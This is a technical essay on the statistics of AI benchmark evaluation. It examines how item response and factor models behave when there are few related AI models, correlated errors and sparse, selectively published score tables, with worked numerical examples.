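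Combining binary scores with probabilities requires both formats to have the same average, but real data cast doubt on this. An AI model that always assigns 40 percent to the right option and 20 percent to each of the others averages 0.4 when scored by probability, but 1 when scored on whether its most probable option is right. For 22 AI models in both collections, the binary HELM scores tended to give higher abilities than the leaderboard's probabilities. Most of the difference in average scores disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu replaced each set of probabilities with the most probable option. The two sources also used different prompts, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

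Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that the classical results behind their method do not prove consistency when the numbers of abilities and item parameters grow together. Extending the SVD theorem to scores between 0 and 1 looks feasible, because its first decomposition relies on independent entries with the right averages and a variance of at most 1/4, and all such scores meet the variance limit. But this is a conjecture, and the false-average problem would remain.

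The May 2026 framework on whose data mirt failed is faster but does not fill the gap. It accepts only right or wrong answers and fits a single factor. At each step it replaces the likelihood with a quadratic function, which makes the step a least-squares problem. On the six leaderboard benchmarks it ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. The paper proves that the algorithm converges, meaning that its successive estimates settle down as it runs, but it does not prove consistency.

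The paper also proves an identifiability result, that all solutions with the same probabilities rank the AI models, the discriminations and the intercepts in the same order. For intercepts, this holds only if the zero point of the ability scale is fixed. Suppose two items have discriminations 1 and 2 and intercepts 0.5 and 0, so that the first seems easier. Lowering every ability by 1 and raising the intercepts to 1.5 and 2 leaves all probabilities unchanged, but now the second item seems easier. Such shifts don't change the rankings of AI models or discriminations.

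## Few AI models, and many of them related

Educational tests usually have many more test-takers than items. The TOEFL trial that Haberman analysed, for example, had 2,720 people and 71 items. AI benchmarks, by contrast, together supply tens of thousands of items, while an evaluator often has answers from fewer than a hundred AI models.

### A matrix with more columns than rows

Much of the theory carries over by symmetry. Transposing the matrix only swaps the abilities and loadings in the inner product a_j·θ_i, although the intercepts still belong to the items. The error bound for joint maximum likelihood depends on 1/N + 1/J, which stays the same when N and J are swapped.

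Some details of the methods do have to change, such as the two-step SVD method's noise threshold of 1.01√N, which is meant for matrices with at least as many rows as columns. With N = 100 AI models and J = 34,000 items, the threshold is about 10. In a matrix of that shape filled with coin flips (after subtracting the average of ½), every singular value lies between roughly 87 and 97, so the default threshold would discard none of the noise. Basing the threshold on √J instead of √N fixes this.

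In human testing, perfect scores cause problems when a person gets every item right. With few AI models, they also cause problems when every model solves the same item, because that item's difficulty then has no finite estimate. Suppose every AI model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 34,000 items. If there were 100 AI models, all of them would solve about one item by luck, but with 30 models that number would rise to about 1,400.

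The number of models, N, limits accuracy because each item's loadings are estimated from only N answers, however many other items there are. The table below gives the standard error of the estimated discrimination for an item of medium difficulty whose true discrimination is 1. It assumes that the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution and that the analyst knows them exactly, which is the most that adding other items could achieve.

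| AI models (N) | Standard error of the discrimination |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 4,272 | 0.04 |

With 30 AI models, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the data can hardly distinguish a useless item from an excellent one.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) ran into the same limit with coding agents. Each agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, prompts and retries. Bulut divided the differences in agents' ability into parts due to the language model, the scaffold, and the specific pairing of the two. The effects of model and scaffold can be separated only where several language models share several scaffolds, so Bulut could use only 35 agents, built from 10 language models and 10 scaffolds. Although these agents produced 17,500 answers on 500 tasks, the interval for the language models' share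 ran from 54 to 93 percent because there were only ten language models.

### The growth conditions in numbers

The same imbalance affects the error bars on abilities. Cui and Xu's condition for these error bars comes from a leftover error. Relative to the standard error, this leftover error is of order √J/N + 1/√J, ignoring slowly growing factors, where J is the number of items and N the number of models. The second term vanishes as the test gets longer, but the first vanishes only if J is small compared with N². Any sizeable AI benchmark meets the corresponding condition for loadings.

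With 100 AI models, N² is 10,000. A collection of 34,000 items is therefore not small by comparison, and √J/N is 1.84.

Two studies of correlated answers use matrices that are useful for comparison. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses 395 AI models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) include 71 from HELM.

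| Matrix | N | J | √J/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU items | 4,272 | 13,232 | 0.03 |
| Most lopsided simulation by Cui and Xu | 300 | 600 | 0.08 |
| First Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks | 395 | 28,659 | 0.43 |
| HELM, MMLU items | 71 | 14,042 | 1.67 |
| The example above | 100 | 34,000 | 1.84 |

These ratios are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The theorem gives no constants, and it describes matrices that grow without limit, so no single matrix can satisfy or violate its condition. The ratios also omit the slow factors, which are all at least 1 and would only make the condition stricter. However, coverage in the simulations was close to the nominal 95 percent, which suggests that the condition is already stricter than necessary. Theory and simulation both support the error bars at a ratio of 0.08, but neither supports them at 1.84.

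Suppose that every loading is 1 and that a model has an even chance of answering each item correctly, so that the standard error of an ability is 2/√34,000, or 0.011. Suppose also that estimating the loadings leaves an error of exactly 1/N, or 0.01. The nominal 95 percent interval would then contain the true ability about 85 percent of the time. With ten times as many items, coverage would fall to 17 percent, because the interval would shrink while the error from the loadings stayed the same. The estimate would still be within a few hundredths of the true ability. The error matters little when comparing a strong AI model with a weak one, but it matters a lot for a near-tie at the top of a leaderboard.

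Bayesian error bars have the same problem. Cui and Xu also prove that the estimated posterior distribution of an ability is approximately normal, without any condition relating J to N². But that result describes only the shape of the distribution around the estimate. Getting the estimate close enough to the true ability again requires J to be small compared with N².

The theorem also uses a scale on which the abilities of the AI models in the sample have mean 0 and variance 1. If the 100 models were random draws from a larger population, their average ability would differ from the population's by about 0.1, ten times the standard error above. An ability of 1.00 ± 0.02 is therefore precise only as a measure of where an AI model stands among these 100.

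### What fails in simulations with few AI models

All this assumes that the software finds the right estimate in the first place. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether it does. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices from three common item response models, and tried to recover the known values with four kinds of software:

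- marginal maximum likelihood;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores plausible parameter values by random sampling;
- variational inference, which approximates the distribution of plausible values by a simpler one;
- a pseudo-Siamese neural network, which estimates abilities and item parameters together.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced the neural method in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and used it to judge the quality of 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items.

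Jiang and colleagues checked the estimators' rankings of AI models, performance predictions and item parameters across 18,000 simulation conditions. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones ran, but could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. So the methods that can handle 40,000 items are the least reliable for a small or clustered set of AI models, which is the usual situation.

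Cui and Xu's theorem allows the assumed ability distribution to be wrong, but it covers only the exact maximum of the marginal likelihood. Variational and neural methods replace that maximum with something easier to compute, so the guarantee does not extend to them. The finding about abilities that are not normally distributed therefore does not contradict the theorem.

Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, which is consistent with the standard error of 0.48 in the table above. With 15, the fit can fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted the 2PL to 15 AI models, with a penalty to keep the discriminations near 1. The penalty worked, but abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the algorithm had not converged after 333 rounds. The paper cites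 a rule of thumb that a stable 2PL needs at least 200 test-takers.

Simpler equations need fewer rows. In the same study, a one-parameter fit to the 15 AI models converged and preserved their ranking exactly. Following the advice of Jiang and colleagues to simulate from one's own fitted equation, Bulut generated artificial leaderboards from 15 language models and 6 scaffolds, with 30 or 60 percent of the 90 possible pairs tested. A Rasch-type equation recovered task difficulties with a correlation of 0.96 and the tested agents' abilities with a correlation of 0.99. On the real data, with 166 runs, Rasch and 2PL abilities correlated at 0.995. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can therefore often omit discriminations, but recovering several factors requires loadings, because they define the factors.

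Many published analyses also give readers no way to spot the problem. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that the neural method and its baselines report only point estimates. It adds error bars to a neural fit after training and finds that they are well calibrated only when item difficulty is also treated as uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues simulated answers from item response models, in which one test-taker's answers are independent of another's once their abilities are fixed. Real AI models are often related, which causes estimation failures beyond those in the simulations.

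### Similar abilities are not the same as shared mistakes

Open AI models are usually related to one another. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) analyses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million entries and 3.02 million recorded links from parent to child. The links cover fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model), merging, adapters (added components), and compression.

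Related AI models tend to have similar abilities, which the theorem for joint maximum likelihood allows. But recovering the loadings requires abilities that vary in all K directions, and those of related models may not. Suppose 100 AI models belong to four families, and all members of a family have identical abilities. The models then have only four distinct sets of abilities. Four points span at most three directions around their average, so nobody could recover more than three factors from the matrix, whatever its size. Abilities do vary within real families, and removing related models may change little. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) sorted 148 frontier AI models into 96 families by name and kept the best scorer from each. Its estimate of the effective number of dimensions fell only from 4.80 to 4.33.

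Shared mistakes are more serious. If a parent model has learned a false date, models fine-tuned from it will probably repeat the error, and models distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers) may too. Two such models then fail the same history question together more often than their history abilities predict. This violates local independence between rows, which the theorems for item response models assume.

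#### Measurements of correlated errors

Kim and colleagues measured how often two AI models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On HELM's MMLU questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On the second Open LLM Leaderboard, with 349 AI models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

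*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. AI models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 AI models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

These figures do not prove that rows depend on each other, because some wrong options attract many models. If 75 percent of the AI models that erred on each question chose the same wrong option, each independently of the others, any two would agree on about 60 percent of their joint errors. Majority votes can also fail without such dependence when some questions are hard for every model, which an item response model already allows for through its difficulty parameters. A response matrix also records every wrong answer as 0, so it does not show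 whether two models chose the same wrong option.

Comparing related AI models with unrelated ones gives better evidence. Under a one-factor model, two AI models of given abilities should agree equally often whether or not they are related. Kim and colleagues ran a regression on Open LLM Leaderboard data that held accuracy fixed. Sharing an architecture still raised agreement on errors by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by 6.6. Agreement also rose with accuracy, so replacing old AI models with stronger ones may not make the rows more independent.

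Yang and Chen measured correlations in correctness itself, which is what the matrix contains. Across items, the correlation between five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, was 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Perhaps fine-tuning leaves stored facts mostly alone and changes how an AI model calculates.

Part of each correlation comes from difficulty that all AI models share. Yang and Chen's equations separate this from a family component. If siblings correlate at ρ_w and unrelated AI models at ρ_b, then the correlation that remains between siblings after removing the shared part is

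ρ = (ρ_w − ρ_b)/(1 − ρ_b).

With the ρ_b of 0.5 that Yang and Chen use for illustration, the MMLU figure gives 0.88 and their illustrative ρ_w of 0.56 gives 0.12. The plausible range is therefore wide and depends on the benchmark as much as on the family.

### How many independent rows are there in 100?

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data, the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts written from the same template, and it works for rows in the same way. If n rows come in families of m, and the remaining correlation within a family is ρ, they carry about as much information about an item's difficulty as

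n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rows. For 100 AI models this gives:

| Families | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 families of 2 | 91 | 71 | 53 |
| 10 families of 10 | 53 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 families of 25 | 29 | 9 | 4 |

With ten families of ten AI models each and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.4, a program that assumes independence underestimates the uncertainty in item difficulty. For an item that each model has an even chance of solving, it reports a standard error of 0.20 for the difficulty, but the true standard error is 0.43. Its 95 percent intervals therefore contain the true difficulty only about 64 percent of the time. Discrimination estimates lose less precision if models in the same family differ in ability, because their answers then provide more information about how the chance of success rises with ability.

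Adding variants of the same families soon stops helping, because the effective number of rows approaches the number of families divided by ρ. With four families and a ρ of only 0.1, it stays below 40 even with thousands of rows. The formula assumes the same correlation among all members of a family, though distant descendants probably share less. When a theorem requires N to grow, the growth has to come from new families.

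The correlation in this formula must exclude shared difficulty, or the result will be too low. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated that five language models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, because their yes votes varied 3.1 times as much from package to package as independent votes would. But some packages contain cryptography and others don't, and models that are all correct also agree, so the 1.6 figure reflects shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes.

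Yang and Chen calculate an effective number for another purpose, to correct for the luck a company benefits from when it privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the best one. Luck helps less if the variants are alike. They report that Meta tested 27 variants before one release of Llama 4. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Related models are easier to compare with each other because their answers are correlated. The higher the correlation, the more noise cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's. At a correlation of 0.94, the standard error of the difference is about a quarter of what it would be for independent answers.

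#### When a family looks like a capability

Related AI models can also create factors. Suppose again that ten AI models among 100 have mistakes that correlate at ρ = 0.4, on 34,000 items that each model has an even chance of answering correctly. Their shared pattern produces a layer in the SVD with a singular value of about 198, compared with about 97 for the largest noise layer. Even a single pair of models with the same correlation would produce a layer with a singular value of about 109. Such patterns are easy to detect because the matrix has so many items, so a scree plot or cross-validation may count them as factors. An analyst who looked only at the loadings could then mistake shared descent from a model such as Qwen for a skill.

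In a sense, these factors are real. Giving each family its own factor would largely restore local independence. But K would then grow with the number of families, and Cui and Xu's theorem requires a fixed K. A factor that involves only ten rows also becomes negligible as N grows, so the theorems do not guarantee its recovery.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) keeps at most five AI models for each combination of owner and family. It also adds family effects to a multidimensional item response model, so that an item can be harder for one family's models than their abilities predict. As a check, it repeats the analysis with a single AI model per combination, and again without any whose names suggest merging, adapters or distillation. Strict filtering can discard most of the data. For example, keeping one model from each of ten families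 of ten leaves only 10 of 100 rows. Keeping all the rows and resampling whole families to calculate the error bars seems a better compromise, provided there are enough families to resample.

### Thirty-five abilities from 41 AI models

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 AI models, 35 open and 6 proprietary. The abilities include areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and six cognitive processes, such as multi-step problem solving. The models' answers came from the mathematics parts of MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

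The answers alone could not support 35 factors. Once the column means are subtracted, the scores of 41 AI models vary in at most 40 directions. An equation with 35 factors can reproduce 35 of those directions, so it would fit almost any data. Without outside information, placing the axes would also involve 35², or 1,225, free choices.

The outside information is a fixed table of the abilities each item requires. A language model proposed the abilities and filled in the table. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked a random 10 percent of the entries. The table determines the number of axes (35), their names and their directions. It works like the design matrix in SkillEval, but with 41 rows instead of 3,811, there is much less evidence for detecting a wrong entry.

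The link function is not fixed in advance either. The probability of a right answer comes from a neural network that takes the quantity

q × (ability − difficulty) × discrimination

for each of the 35 abilities, where q is the table's 0 or 1. Its weights cannot be negative, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. With the published layer sizes, the network has about 400,000 weights, while MATH500 provides 41 × 500 = 20,500 answers. Even with the right table, none of the consistency theorems covers such a fit.

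Zhang, Gong and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for the profile. First, estimated abilities agree with accuracy on the items that the table links to them. The rank correlation exceeds 0.7 on at least two benchmarks for 18 of the 35 abilities, and on all three for nine. But the ability estimates and the accuracies come from the same answers, so a high correlation mainly shows that the fit worked. The abilities with weak correlations had fewer than ten items each. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of ten items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 16 percentage points.

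The second kind is stronger because it compares separate benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in each benchmark, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. The estimates clearly reflect something stable, but it might be a single general mathematical ability, since an AI model that is good at everything would get high estimates for both algebra and geometry on every benchmark. Ruling this out would require showing that algebra estimates from one benchmark predict algebra estimates from another better than geometry estimates do.

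The third is prediction. For items left out of the fit, the method achieved an average AUC above 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 across benchmarks. AUC is the probability that an item an AI model solved gets a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed, so guessing scores 0.5. The baselines that used overall accuracy or a single ability scored exactly 0.5 because they gave all of an AI model's unseen items the same probability.

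The table lets the method tell unseen items apart, and this may explain much of its success. If items labelled "calculus" are harder than items labelled "arithmetic" for every AI model, the labels predict which items a model will fail without its individual profile. A fair baseline would estimate each label's difficulty from all 41 AI models together and use the same estimate for every model. Only an improvement over that baseline would be evidence that the AI models have different profiles. Without that evidence, the 35 numbers are best read as smoothed scores on groups of questions that a language model and a few experts put together.

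## Sparse and uneven coverage of the matrix

Evaluators rarely run every AI model on every item. Each run takes time and money, and companies choose which results to publish when they announce a new AI model, so a table that combines results from many sources is mostly empty. The consistency theorems described so far assume a full table. Statisticians have extended several of them to tables with gaps, but whether the extensions apply depends on why the gaps are there.

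### Why a cell is empty

Scores are missing completely at random if every cell in the matrix has the same chance of being filled, regardless of the AI model, the item or the value of the score. An evaluator who can fill only a tenth of the matrix can meet this condition by choosing the cells at random. Published AI results almost never come from random selection.

Often a score is missing because of a known fact about the AI model or the item. Text-only AI models have no scores on questions with images, and few people test a 2023 AI model on a 2026 benchmark. Statisticians call a score "missing at random" if, once such facts are known, its absence gives no further information about its value. Raw averages are misleading in this case, because an AI model that mostly took hard new tests looks weak. An item response model can correct for this because it estimates each item's difficulty.

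A missing entry is damaging when it is missing because of the score itself, as when a company leaves a benchmark out of its announcement because its AI model did badly. Suppose the data are single answers that follow a logistic curve, and a company publishes every right answer but only half of the wrong ones. An AI model with probability P of solving an item then has published odds of P/[½(1 − P)], twice the true odds, so the log-odds rise by log 2, or 0.69. The shift is the same on every item, so it looks exactly like higher ability, and adding more items from the same company does not reduce it.

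Chen and colleagues rule this case out in their work on joint maximum likelihood by assuming that, once the abilities and item parameters are fixed, whether a cell is empty is independent of the answer it would have held. The likelihood is then the same product as before, taken over only the filled cells. Evaluators may still test strong AI models more thoroughly than weak ones, because joint likelihood estimates each ability directly. Marginal likelihood is more prone to error from this uneven testing because it averages over the same distribution of ability for every row, although a nearly empty row would be more likely to belong to a weak AI model. The error becomes small when every row has many answers.

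### How many filled cells are enough?

For their theorems, Chen and colleagues make the stricter assumption that entries are missing completely at random. Let n be the expected number of filled cells, so that each cell independently holds an answer with probability n/(NJ). The remaining conditions are the same as for a complete matrix. If

n ≥ (N + J) log(NJ),

then, with probability at least 1 − C₁/(N + J),

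(1/NJ) Σ_i Σ_j (M̂_ij − M_ij)² ≤ C₂ √((N + J)/n),

where M_ij is again the sum d_j + a_j·θ_i. The average on the left runs over all cells, including the empty ones. With the same two extra conditions on abilities and loadings as in the complete case, the average error of the loadings also tends to zero, up to a rotation.

The factor N + J reflects the number of unknowns. One reason for the logarithm is that choosing entries at random leaves some rows and columns empty. If 1,000 AI models have an average of three answers each, about 50 of them will have none. If the average is about seven, which is the natural log of 1,000, only about one will have none.

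The guarantee is weak for a table that only just meets the threshold. When n equals (N + J) log(NJ), the bound is C₂/√log(NJ). This is 0.33 × C₂ for a table of 84 by 133, and still 0.19 × C₂ for a table of a million by a million.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a table of benchmark scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. They looked up every other AI model those sources mentioned, and continued until they found nothing new. By May 2026 they had 4,493 scores for 188 AI models on 316 benchmarks. They merged near-duplicate AI models and benchmarks, and kept only AI models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 2,604 scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks. They used the table to develop BenchPress, a method that predicts an AI model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it has.

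| Table | N | J | Filled cells | (N + J) log(NJ) | √((N + J)/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, raw | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 5,540 | 0.33 |
| BenchPress, duplicates merged | 181 | 304 | 4,177 | 5,294 | 0.34 |
| BenchPress, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 2,023 | 0.29 |
| BenchPress, filtered, if it were full | 84 | 133 | 11,172 | 2,023 | 0.14 |
| OpenEval (individual answers) | 444 | 160,000 | 10.7 million | 2.9 million | 0.12 |

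Only the filtered table meets the threshold, but little follows from this. As with a complete matrix, C₂ may be far too large for the bound to be useful in practice. The theorem also applies to right-or-wrong answers, while the BenchPress columns are benchmark averages and a few ratings on other scales.

A more basic problem is that the filled cells are not a random sample. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular AI models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, which violates the uniform sampling that standard guarantees assume. Their filter raises the density by dropping less popular models and benchmarks, but this cannot make the remaining cells random. OpenEval exceeds the threshold by a wider margin, but each of its data sets covers only some of the 444 AI models, so its answers fill whole blocks of the matrix and leave others empty.

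### When coverage looks like a capability

Uneven coverage alone can create a factor if the analyst puts zeros in the empty cells. An SVD needs a full table, so a simple method is to fill the gaps with zeros and then divide every cell by the overall share of cells that have data, to make up for the lost right answers. If every AI model has a 0.7 chance of answering each item correctly and a random 60 percent of the cells have data, the zero-filled table averages 0.42, and dividing by 0.6 recovers 0.7.

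Now suppose half of the AI models have answers in 90 percent of their cells and the other half in only 30 percent. Overall coverage is still 60 percent, and all the AI models are equally good.

| | Well-covered half | Poorly covered half |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average after zero-filling | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| After dividing by the overall 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.35 |

One "probability" is now greater than 1. The two-step SVD method would reduce it to 0.9999, the default maximum, and convert it to a log-odds of 9.2. A value of 0.35 would become −0.6, so identical AI models would differ by almost 10 in log-odds. Because the gap appears on every item, an analyst would probably interpret it as a difference in general ability.

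Coverage often depends on age, with old AI models tested on old items and new AI models on new items. This produces a false factor with positive loadings on the old items and negative loadings on the new ones, which could be mistaken for a specialisation. Coverage that varies only between items does less harm, because subtracting each column's mean removes the difference and leaves errors only in the estimated difficulties.

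A larger table doesn't help, because the singular value of the false layer grows in proportion to √(NJ), as fast as that of a real factor. Dividing each group's values by its coverage does help, since 0.63/0.9 and 0.21/0.3 are both 0.7, but the analyst has to know the groups. A likelihood that skips the empty cells avoids the problem even if the analyst doesn't know the groups, because 70 percent of the recorded answers are right in both.

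### Two factors from a table that is 77 percent empty

BenchPress also skips the empty cells. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, rescales each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, and predicts each cell from the AI model's own average plus two fitted factors. It fits the factors by least squares, alternating between AI models and benchmarks as joint maximum likelihood does. The predictor uses three numbers for each AI model, the average and the two factors, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe an AI model's scores as largely determined by two.

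One of their two reasons for choosing two factors is predictive accuracy. They hid some of the scores, filled in the table using a standard matrix-completion method with different numbers of factors (K), and found the lowest error on the hidden scores at K = 2, for both raw scores and log-odds. With log-odds, K = 2 also gave the best results when they predicted newer AI models using factors learned from older ones.

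The number of factors K that predicts best can be smaller than the true number. Even with K = 2, a model of an 84 × 133 table has 561 free parameters, or one for every 4.6 observed scores. With K = 5 it has 1,188, or one for every 2.2, before any scores are held out for testing. A real factor that affects only a few benchmarks can therefore add more noise than information to the predictions.

The other reason comes from parts of the matrix that have no gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the largest fully observed blocks they could find at several sizes, centred the columns, and applied an SVD to each block. The last column below gives the share that two components would explain if all directions in the block were equally important.

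| Benchmarks | AI models | First component | First two components | Two components, minimum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The dominant first component is clearly real within these blocks, but even the largest block contains only 168 of the 2,604 scores. A block of six AI models can vary in at most five dimensions after the column means are subtracted, and a block of four benchmarks can show at most four factors. The blocks are also complete only because those benchmarks are commonly run on those AI models. A skill that matters only on specialised benchmarks, such as searching the web in Chinese, cannot appear in a block that contains none of them. The blocks are good evidence of a strong general factor among popular benchmarks, but weak evidence that the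 other 120 or more benchmarks add only one further dimension.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the first factor as general capability. When they checked it against only the reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. They interpret the second factor as a leaning towards certain domains, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. This factor may also reflect the benchmarks' age. Two of the five benchmarks at the mathematics end are mathematics contests from 2026, while the coding end includes MBPP+ and RepoQA, which are years older. The factors come from the completed table, where 77 percent of the entries are predictions, so much of any contrast between old and new benchmarks rests on those predictions.

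#### How accurate the predictions are

| Test | Median error in points | Revealed scores count as zero errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each AI model's scores hidden | 4.6 | No |
| Five best benchmarks revealed | 3.9 | Yes |
| Five best cheap benchmarks revealed | 4.6 | Yes |
| Newly released AI model, 1 score revealed | 9.2 | Yes |
| Newly released AI model, 5 scores revealed | 4.8 | Yes |
| Newly released AI model, 10 scores revealed | 2.6 | Yes |

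The first row is the cleanest test. In the others, Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a perfect prediction, which lowers the median error even if the remaining predictions are no better. If an AI model has 30 published scores and 10 are revealed, a third of the "errors" are zero, and the reported median is really about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. This accounts for some of the fall from 9.2 to 2.6. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five best benchmarks by searching the same table they used to measure how well those benchmarks work. The tests on new releases are stricter in another respect, because for each of the 27 AI models the training data contained only earlier releases.

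Predictions with an error of 4.6 points are still useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5. When two AI models differed by at least 5 points on a benchmark, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for all pairs that were not tied. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to predict the hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks and 3.5 with them, so the names add information beyond the scores.

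Prediction errors are probably larger on the empty cells than on the scores hidden for testing, because the empty cells lie mostly in thinly covered rows and columns, while the test scores come mostly from well-covered ones. Predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three quarters of a benchmark's training scores, and when they hid more of the scores in an AI model's row.

Selective publication adds an error that no test on published scores can detect. Suppose that scores scatter around their predictable level with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that companies publish only the scores above that level. The published scores then average 4 points above the level and the withheld ones 4 points below. A method trained on the published scores would predict other published scores without bias but overestimate the withheld ones by about 8 points. Nobody knows how strong this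 effect is in the BenchPress table. About four in five of its scores come from AI companies' publications, but these include scores for rivals' models, for which companies have an incentive to publish low scores instead. An evaluator could measure the effect by running the benchmarks for a random sample of the empty cells.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos claim only to predict what one would extrapolate from the public record, which is sensible for a forecasting tool. They report that the method also works on tables built from HELM and Every Eval Ever. Recovering factors is harder than forecasting because the theory has to account for the pattern of missing scores.

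### Theory for scattered gaps

Chen and colleagues bound the average error, so individual cells can still be badly wrong. *A Generalized Latent Factor Model Approach to Mixed-data Matrix Completion* (Chen and Li, 2022) proves that the largest error also tends to zero, including for tables that mix right-or-wrong answers, marks, counts and continuous scores. The method starts from any estimate that is accurate on average and extracts the item loadings from it by SVD. It then holds those loadings fixed while re-estimating each AI model's abilities from that model's answers, and uses the new abilities to re-estimate each item's loadings.

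The method re-estimates an AI model's abilities using loadings that the model's own answers helped determine. If a share π of the cells is filled, this dependence can inflate the error bound by a factor of 1/√π, about 2 at BenchPress's 23 percent and 10 at 1 percent. Chen and Li remove this factor by splitting the AI models into two random halves and using the loadings from one half to estimate abilities in the other.

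Their theorem allows the chance that a cell is filled to vary, provided that the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest stays bounded as the table grows. It can therefore apply to a table with 90 percent coverage in one half and 30 percent in the other, but not to one with cells that could never be filled, such as a retired AI model's score on a new benchmark. The theorem also requires the number of answers per AI model to grow faster than the cube of log(NJ). For BenchPress, that cube is about 810, while the average AI model has 31 scores. The condition concerns growth and sets no minimum for a given table, but the gap suggests that the theorem describes much larger tables.

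#### Error bars for a table with gaps

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, add error bars for several factors and a nonlinear link function. They return to strictly uniform sampling, in which every cell has the same chance of being filled. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A two-step SVD of the zero-filled table gives a first estimate.
2. A refinement re-estimates each AI model's abilities with the item parameters fixed, and each item's parameters with the abilities fixed.
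3. Gradient descent, which improves all the parameters together in small steps, increases the likelihood of the filled cells.

Huang and Gu prove their result for the estimates the procedure produces, rather than for the exact maximum of the likelihood. In large tables, the errors in any one AI model's estimated abilities are approximately normal and as small as they would be if the analyst knew all the item parameters. The same holds for items. From this they derive intervals for abilities, loadings, ranks and the probabilities in the empty cells.

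Like the theorem, the method assumes uniform sampling, because its first stage divides the zero-filled table by a single overall coverage rate. This is the calculation that gave 1.05 and 0.35 above. The later stages use only filled cells and might correct a poor initial estimate, but the proof relies on a good one.

Huang and Gu's requirement on the number of answers grows like a logarithm raised to the power 4K, where K is the number of factors. They describe this requirement as mild, but with three factors and 5,055 AI models, the logarithm to the 12th power is about 150 billion. An asymptotic condition shouldn't be read that literally, but it means that simulations are the better guide to tables of realistic size. Huang and Gu simulated 2,000 test-takers, 1,500 items and two factors, and constructed bands that should contain the values for all the empty cells at once in 95 percent of runs.

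| Share of cells filled | Runs in which the bands covered every empty cell | Average width of a rank interval (out of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.5% | 1,444 |
| 30% | 99.5% | 768 |
| 50% | 99.5% | 590 |
| 90% | 100% | 438 |

When only 10 percent of the matrix is filled, the bands miss the true values too often, even though the gaps are random and each test-taker has about 150 answers. The rank intervals contained all the true ranks in every run, but mostly because they are so wide. At 10 percent coverage, a typical interval spans almost three quarters of the possible ranks.

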